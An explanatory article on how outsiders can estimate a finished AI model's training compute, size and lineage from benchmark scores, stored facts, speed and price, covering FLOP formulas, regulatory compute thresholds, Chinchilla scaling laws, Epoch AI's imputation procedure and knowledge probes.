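# Inferring a finished AI model's training compute and origins from what the model can do

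## Training compute, and why anyone would estimate it from the model alone

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It roughly indicates a model's capability and cost, and some legal duties in the European Union and California depend on it. Few developers publish the figure, but researchers can estimate it, along with the model's size and ancestry, from what outsiders can observe about the finished model: its test scores, the facts it can recall, its speed and price, and the mistakes it shares with other models.

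A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them, called its architecture. The number of parameters is the model's size. Small models have a few billion; Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses its parameters to predict each next token. During training, a computer compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Large models train on trillions of tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token, so they do less computation per token than their size suggests.

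Pretraining is the first long training run, on broad text data, and it usually takes most of the compute. Post-training then shapes the resulting model, for instance through fine-tuning on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case, but they wrote before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

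The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, that adds up to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that pace, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the point at which the EU's heavier duties for AI models begin.

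### Two direct counts

Someone with the right records can count training compute directly. One way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilization, meaning the share of that peak the chips reached. Chips always fall short of their peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data. For example, OpenAI wrote that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model it built in 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (2,500 days of work for a single Nvidia V100 chip). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, multiplies 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, by the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations a second and by a utilization of 0.3. The result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The utilization is an assumption, and so is the number format the chips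 worked in, which affects the peak speed. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak, and at 50% the same 2,500 days would give 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

The other way starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, P covers only the active parameters. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token forward through the model to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Running the error backward to find out how to shift each parameter takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies under the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

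The formula leaves out some computation, mainly a part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% lower than the detailed result of 4.06 × 10^25.

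The hardware count and the parameter count usually give similar estimates. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found them within a factor of two of each other, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Epoch AI works mostly from published papers and favours the parameter count where it can get the details, because a hardware count typically requires guessing the utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware count to regulators because chip logs cover every kind of training work and reveal less of a developer's recipe than parameter and token numbers do.

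All of this assumes the inputs are known. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure the figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. So even a "direct" count is imprecise for some of the best-known models, unless the developer discloses the inputs.

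### The thresholds

Lawmakers adopted training compute as a measure because of scaling laws, fitted formulas in which a model's error falls smoothly as its size, training data and training compute grow. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, which gives them more potential to cause harm. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and that a compute threshold spares small firms because compute tracks cost. But they consider compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it only as a first filter to select models for closer testing.

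| Training compute above | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's proposed treaty | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act guidelines | A model that generates, for example, text counts as general-purpose and carries basic duties |
| 10^23 FLOP of post-training | MIRI's proposed treaty | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's proposed treaty | Ban on any training |
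| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk": the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a "frontier model", with transparency duties for its developer |

The EU's 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act, while its 10^23 threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, uses 10^26. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it.

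The treaty is only a draft, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American institute that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Its limits are so low because it is meant to stop progress altogether, and since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, they chose a cautious figure. The EU and California want only to single out the most advanced models, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Two existing models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, would both have broken the treaty's ban. When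 a model is near a limit, a small uncertainty in the estimate can change which side it falls on. ImageGPT is below the treaty's lowest limit if we assume 30% utilization and above it if we assume 50%.

A model's training compute also depends on which operations are counted. Scaling laws describe pretraining, and Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. The European Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate its own private training data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count all 100. Failed experiments are not counted. Two people could therefore honestly report different totals for the same model, and anyone estimating from outside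 has to choose which total to estimate.

### Who supplies the number today

Under the AI Act, the developer estimates its model's training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. It may use any method it judges accurate to within 30%, as long as it documents its assumptions. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, developers publish their own documents and may redact trade secrets if they keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. MIRI's treaty would also have developers report their code, data and estimated FLOP, but it would rely much less on their word, because clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's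 H100 chips (or their equivalent) would have to be in monitored facilities with inspectors on site.

Erben and colleagues see two ways for a developer to cheat under the EU's system. It can report too little compute for a model or fail to report the model at all. To catch underreporting, they suggest asking for both direct counts and comparing them; a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of a breach. But a developer that invents a consistent set of chip hours, parameters and tokens would pass. They acknowledge this, since certainty would require access to the hardware. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers own theirs. The comparison also can't detect a model that was never reported.

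### Working backward from the model

Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error, and later research links that error to scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that one could use the relationship "in reverse order": test the model, look up how much compute usually goes with such scores, and so estimate its pretraining compute. The developer would not have to hand over any sensitive technical information. They suggest using this both to verify the training runs that developers declare and to find those they don't, for example through spot checks on models that supposedly lie well below the threshold. The study gives the idea a single paragraph, with no figure for how far off the estimates are likely to be, and it represents its authors' views, not the Commission's. Epoch AI already fills some gaps in its database this way,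 using a procedure explained in the next section.

Training compute is only one of four things an inspector might want to know about a model.

- How much compute went into it? The answer decides which threshold applies.
- How large is it? Size is one of the two factors in the parameter count, so it narrows the range for compute even when the number of tokens is unknown.
- What did the developer build it from? This can change the legal result by itself. When a developer starts from existing weights (another word for parameters) or merges several sets of them, the Commission's guidelines add the compute behind those weights to the new model's total. Under MIRI's treaty a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be lawful, with approval, as the pretraining of a new model, and illegal as post-training of an old one.
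- Does the developer have other models, which it has neither released nor declared? This is really a question about the developer, and the model on the table may have little bearing on it.

How well an inspector can estimate a model's training compute, size and origin depends on their access to the model. The most limited kind is black-box access, which anyone can buy through a public API, a connection that lets a program send a model questions and read its answers. The inspector can run benchmarks, probe for obscure facts, time the replies, note the price and compare the model's mistakes with those of other models. The results can inform all three estimates, but the inspector can't see the model's parameters.

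Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which removes much of the guesswork about its size. An inspector can count the parameters, see from the architecture how many are active, and compare their values with those of another model to look for lineage, the descent of one model's weights from another's. But the download does not normally show how many tokens the developer trained on, and a compute estimate needs that number as well as the parameter count. A large token count can outweigh a small size. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with only 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is around 1.7 times the compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, which is more than six times as large.

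The developer's own chip logs, utilization figures, token counts and descriptions of each training phase supply the rest. With these records, an inspector can make both direct counts and needs to infer compute from test scores only to check whether the records are true. A cloud company's billing data is a partial substitute. It shows what hardware a customer had and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of any run there, but not how much of that time went into a particular model. Records can also reveal models that the developer never announced, but only if the records are complete, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would presumably leave it out. For that case, Erben and colleagues turn to other evidence, such as chip sales, energy use and satellite images of data centres.

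## From test scores to training compute

A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, has the most direct link to its training compute. At the AI company DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

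L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (P in the previous section) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks toward zero as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training, and it shrinks toward zero as D grows.

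The team tested its findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is now named after it. The constants printed in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, Chinchilla's size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, and adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

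### One loss, many possible training runs

An inspector could not work out N and D from the loss alone, because a small model can make up for its size with more training. A model with 8 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens would have a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.073, so its loss would be about 1.94, like Chinchilla's. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 1.2 × 10^24 for the smaller model, twice as much.

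Every loss corresponds to a curve of such pairs. The pair on this curve that needs the least compute is about 30 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, at 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute rises without limit in both directions from there, because a smaller model needs more tokens to reach the same loss, and a model trained on fewer tokens needs more parameters. So the loss gives a minimum for training compute but no maximum. The minimum holds only for DeepMind's 2022 recipe, and developers find more efficient recipes every year.

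Real models can use far more compute than the minimum needed to reach their loss. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens, which took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, which a 16-billion-parameter model could have reached with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who used that minimum as the estimate would have underestimated Gopher's compute by a factor of more than four.

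The constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. Their refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. They had also rounded the constants for print. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

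Here is the same calculation with each set of constants:

| Constants | Chinchilla's loss | Cheapest model with that loss | What an 8-billion-parameter model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.937 | 30 billion parameters, 2.7 trillion tokens, 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 25–26 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.921 | 39 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens, 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 56 trillion tokens, 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
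| 2024 refit | 1.974 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | No number of tokens is enough |

The refit changes the minimum compute by only about 20%, but it overturns the result for the small model. With the refit constants, the small model's size term is 0.173, which is already more than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined (0.157), so no amount of data would bring it to Chinchilla's loss. The example of 8 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens therefore works only with the printed constants. The minimum is much more reliable than any claim about a combination of parameters and tokens far from it.

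Modern training runs are also far outside the range of the original data. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, tested the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. In one collection, the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and about four times as large when the fit used only some of the runs. Researchers still widely use the Chinchilla fitting method, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the starting values for its search are entirely heuristic.

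### Small models trained on extra data

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also pays for computation every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* explains that a smaller model is usually better for keeping that cost down, and the developer can make up for its size by training it for longer.

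Developers now routinely train models on far more tokens than the rule suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the suggested amount. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the suggested amount.

OLMo-7B took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but by the refitted formula, a model with 21 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with half of that. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.7 times the minimum for its loss. These figures are rough, since Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are 30 times the most that DeepMind used in the original experiments. But they suggest that the minimum underestimates the training compute of models like these by a factor of about two. The error is always in the same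 direction, so an inspector who knew the model's size could correct for much of it.

A bigger obstacle is that outsiders can rarely measure the right loss. The formula's constants depend on the text DeepMind used and how it split that text into tokens. Public APIs often return only a model's answers, not the probabilities needed to calculate loss, and post-training changes those probabilities anyway. That leaves benchmark scores, which anyone with access to the model can collect.

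### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to impute unknown training compute, which means estimating it from a curve fitted to models whose compute is known.

1. Collect models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks, such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises and flattens again near 100%. In its simplest form, s = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b × log C)), where s is the score, C is training compute, and a and b are constants for that benchmark.
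3. Run the curve backward for the model with unknown compute: log C = (ln(s/(1 − s)) − a)/b.
4. Cross-validate: leave out some of the scores, repeat the calculation and check that the estimates remain reasonable.
5. Where possible, restrict the fit to models whose developers get a similar amount of capability from each FLOP. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI kept only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more so.
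6. Combine the result with any other evidence about the developer's computing resources.

Cross-validation can test whether an estimate depends on one or two lucky scores, but not whether the hidden model's developer was as efficient as the developers of the models in the fit, because an unusually good training recipe may raise all of the hidden model's scores together. Restricting the fit to similar models is meant to deal with this, but it requires judging how efficiently the hidden model was trained before knowing how much compute it took.

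Hardware evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the training recipe. Suppose test scores suggest an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer had only 10,000 A100 chips for 90 days. At 40% utilization, those chips could have performed about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Either the developer was about three times as efficient as the models used in the fit, or the hardware information is incomplete, or the scores are misleading.

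Epoch AI used the procedure in a study of how quickly Chinese and other developers were increasing their training compute. Its database lacked figures for some important models as of 7 January 2025, so Epoch AI imputed them for 11, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It called these estimates more speculative than most and kept them out of the database. The study found that training compute had grown by about 2.9 times a year among leading Chinese models since late 2021, and by 4.8 times a year among leading models from elsewhere. Including the 11 estimates made no noticeable difference. That makes the trend more credible, but it's weak evidence that any one of the estimates is accurate, because errors in a few models have little effect on a trend over several years.

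Epoch AI warns against using imputed estimates to study how benchmark scores relate to compute. An imputed model lies close to the curve by construction, so including it would make the relationship look tighter than it is. It would also hide gains in efficiency. If a developer reached a given score with half the usual compute, the procedure would still assign its model the usual amount. The database records the method behind each estimate so that users can filter out imputed ones.

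### How errors grow when the curve runs backward

Benchmark scores change slowly with compute, so a small error in a score produces a large error in the compute estimate. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A 5-point error in the score would therefore make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of 10^(5/12), or about 2.6. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that error could put the estimate as low as 3.8 × 10^24 or as high as 2.6 × 10^25. A 10-point error would make it wrong by a factor of almost 7.

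A benchmark where scores rise faster with training compute should give more precise estimates. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a 5-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of only 2. But Denain found this trend much noisier, and larger errors in the scores could easily erase the advantage.

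Both slopes are averages, and a sigmoid is flatter near its ends. At a score of s, its slope is proportional to s × (1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A one-point error at 95% therefore shifts the estimate about as much as a five-point error at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example using Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. On the post's curve, a model that scores 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, would be at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75 points. At a score of 95%, the margin grows to 4 points. The post warns against trusting its exact curves, but the margin widens near the ends of any sigmoid.

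The score also carries almost no information about compute at the bottom of the curve. Most models below 10^24 FLOP scored little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they failed to parse the format of the questions. MIRI's proposed treaty has limits at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so its inspectors would need easier benchmarks.

The "known" compute figures also contain errors. For GLM-4, a Chinese model, Epoch AI had the developer's statement that training used ten trillion tokens, but only an outsider's guess that the model had 200 billion parameters. These figures give an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is off by a factor of two if the parameter guess is. Random errors in compute also tend to make the fitted curve flatter than the true one, so using it to estimate compute from test scores exaggerates the differences in compute between models.

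Test scores also depend on the training recipe. DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, all recent when Denain wrote, outscored older models with the same training compute. Estimating the newer models' compute from a curve for the older ones would therefore give too high a figure.

Using many benchmarks reduces only some of these errors. If nine benchmarks each gave an estimate that was off by a factor of 2.6, and the errors were independent, averaging the estimates on a logarithmic scale would typically cut the error to a factor of about 1.4. But an efficient model is likely to do better than expected for its compute on most benchmarks at once, and averaging doesn't remove the resulting overestimate.

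### Predicting scores is easier than inferring compute

Epoch AI's choice of sigmoids comes from its own earlier study, Owen's *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), which fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training scale to predict future scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Owen's finding that scores follow a rough sigmoid as compute grows, and his warning that prediction is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve.

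Owen predicted scores from compute, and a gentle slope doesn't hurt those predictions. On GPQA Diamond, a twofold error in a model's compute changes the predicted score by less than 4 points. But when we estimate compute from the score, a 4-point error in the score changes the estimate by a factor of more than two. So benchmark scores can be quite predictable from compute and still give poor estimates of it.

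Owen also pooled models from different families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer builds with much the same methods. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pointed out that families may differ in how efficiently they use compute, and built their method around those differences. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering subjects including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined ones. The first combined score, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

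Within a family, the main combined score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between model families. To estimate a hidden model's compute by running the equation backward, an inspector needs the values for that model's family, which requires at least two other models from the family with known compute. If the developer never publishes compute figures, outsiders have no data to fit.

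The researchers fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted how 30 larger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions from the combined scores were accurate, while those from training compute were much worse, which the researchers attributed to differences in how efficiently model families use compute. The same differences would affect any attempt to infer compute from capability across families.

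Ruan and colleagues calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model's performance, rather than estimating the compute that model actually used. This is a form of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the developer's efficiency relative to a reference recipe. It has a clear meaning even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Any estimate from benchmark scores is initially an estimate of effective compute. To convert it to actual FLOP, an inspector needs separate evidence of the developer's efficiency.

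### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An inspector could start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The index assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% on WeirdML takes an improvement of about 35 index points, but on ARC-AGI it takes only about 13. Near the middle of its curve, a 5-point error in a WeirdML score therefore corresponds to about 2.5 index points, and in an ARC-AGI score to about 1.

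The index is calculated without any information about training compute, so estimating compute from it would avoid the circularity of reusing imputed figures. It also covers a much wider range of ability than any single benchmark, which helps with the flat ends of the curves.

Converting the index to compute is the weak step. Ho and colleagues, whose paper describes an earlier version of the index, fitted the equation capability = k × ln(compute) + b. They estimated k for each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. They could not explain why the last figure was so low.

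That uncertainty has a large effect when two models differ widely in capability. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. With the average k of 0.168 and no change in b, GPT-5 would have needed about 500 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The factor is about 190 with a k of 0.20, and over 6,000 with a k of 0.12. None of these is a sensible estimate of what OpenAI used, because b rises as recipes improve and because OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to reason at length before answering. The method should do much better for two models of similar date and type. If their capabilities differ by 0.1, the implied difference in training compute is a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, depending on k.

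In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the index's statistical method with a Bayesian one, which Epoch AI's *Publications* describes as giving "better-justified uncertainty estimates". The earlier method found a single best value for each model and drew error bars by checking how far that value could move before the fit became noticeably worse. The new method produces a probability distribution over each model's plausible values, and Epoch AI reports the middle 90% of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing their values at 130 and 150.

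These ranges would help an inspector to separate noise in the scores from other sources of error. Epoch AI's table of leading models gives o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, an index value of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The whole interval corresponds to about a threefold range in compute if we use Ho and colleagues' average k and convert between the scales using the gap between the two fixed models. This range accounts only for uncertainty about the model's capability. The Bayesian revision doesn't reduce the uncertainties about k and the developer's efficiency, which are likely to be larger.

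The index has other drawbacks for estimating compute. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value can change when new models or benchmarks are added, even if its own scores stay the same, and developers can optimize for particular benchmarks. Such optimization would make a model look more capable and lead an inspector to overestimate its compute. A single number also can't show differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. To address this, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores models separately on four kinds of ability, including scientific knowledge and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the four scores tracks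 training compute better than the single index.

### The same model can get very different scores

A score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, though all of these methods treat it as a property of the model alone. Those conditions include the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an extreme case. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported two results from the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% under a standard harness meant for comparing models from different companies, and 99.9% under a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the information the model keeps in view.

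The training compute was the same in both cases, but on a benchmark with GPQA Diamond's average slope, a 37-point difference would change the estimated compute by a factor of more than a thousand. Since 99.9% is at the flat end of the curve, the higher score would show only that the model is above some level.

Thinking time has a similar effect. A model often does better if it writes out its reasoning before answering, or if it answers several times and the tester takes the most common answer. Ruan and colleagues tried both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had to fit a separate curve for each way of testing. Access to tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter can also raise scores without changing the model's parameters.

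The obvious remedy is to test every model in the same way, including the models used to fit the curve. This is hard to do with published scores because, as Ho and colleagues note, outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. The Epoch Capabilities Index also takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but it would inflate the compute estimate for a model that can think at length if the curve was fitted mainly to models that can't.

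An inspector with black-box access could rerun all the tests with thinking and tools turned off, as far as the developer allows. This would remove the effect of extra computation during the test, but not the effect of reinforcement learning, which can improve even short answers. The inspector may also have no way of knowing whether the developer's servers add hidden instructions or tools.

### Closed models of 2026

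As of November 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of training compute, from benchmark scores or other evidence, for any closed frontier model released that year. Denain's charts had already left out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lacked a compute estimate. In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member wrote that compute data were much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

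Imputation is harder for the leading closed models, which an inspector would most want to assess. The procedure needs models with known compute, similar efficiency and similar scores, but the best-documented models are mostly open-weight ones with lower scores. An estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2, both released by November 2026, would probably mean extending the curves beyond every model with known compute. An inspector could avoid this by getting confidential compute figures for a few recent models from their developers and using them to fit the curves.

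## From stored facts, speed and price to model size

Outsiders can also estimate a closed model's training compute by first estimating its size. Size limits how many facts a model can store and affects how fast and cheaply a company can run it, so anyone with API access can collect evidence about a model's size.

### How many facts fit into a model

A model can work out many answers it has never seen. Once it has learned arithmetic, for example, it can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. Better training methods let developers fit more of this kind of skill into the same number of parameters. But a model cannot deduce that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810. It must have seen that fact in training and stored it, which takes up room in its parameters.

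This section measures information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Storing a founding year that could be any of about 500 takes 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no choices can distinguish 512 possibilities.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits a model can hold. They made up biographies of up to 20 million people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so that a model could not predict one from another and they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date, one of 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits to store, and an employer, one of 263, takes about 8. A whole biography, including the name, takes about 50 bits, so 20 million of them take about a billion bits.

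The researchers trained models only on these biographies and used the models' accuracy to calculate how much they had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size or the shape of their layers. At that rate, storing all 20 million biographies would take about 500 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

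Real training conditions are less favourable. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless filler, the amount of useful knowledge they stored fell by a factor of 20 after 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model can therefore have many parameters and still know few obscure facts.

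Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They counted the bits needed to write the strings down with and without the model's help, and took the difference as the amount memorized. As they added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models in their table of capacities were tiny, with 80,000 to 7 million parameters.

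Researchers often quote a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from these two studies, but that range isn't universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter in a related experiment where models memorized random labels.

Even with the right constant, an inspector couldn't calculate a model's size by adding up everything it knows and dividing by that constant, because there are far too many facts to ask about. The facts in any practical test take up almost no room in the model. A test of 1,400 founding years, at 9 bits each, contains 12,600 bits, which could fit into about 6,300 parameters. Because a test can only sample a model's knowledge, researchers have to estimate the model's size by comparing its results with those of models of known size.

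### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Bojie Li of Pine AI, a company that makes AI assistants, built such a test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first published in April 2026. The test in the revised version works as follows.

1. Collect 1,400 short factual questions. Li took 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer scientists' publications. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote another 401, but about 82% of the questions it proposed were easy, even when Li asked for hard ones, since it could only ask about what it knew. Li added the rest by hand or from earlier versions of the test.
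2. Sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, from well known to obscure. Six "landmark" models of increasing size answer every question, and a question's tier depends on the smallest landmark that gets it right. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates, because they were often ambiguous.
3. Put the questions to the model under test and have another model mark the answers. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.
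4. Fit a straight line relating the scores of open-weight models to the logarithm of their size. Li used 93 such models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.
5. Run the line backward to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers correctly | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? |
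| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | When did Hunan Normal University open? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | When did Lawrence Heritage State Park open? |
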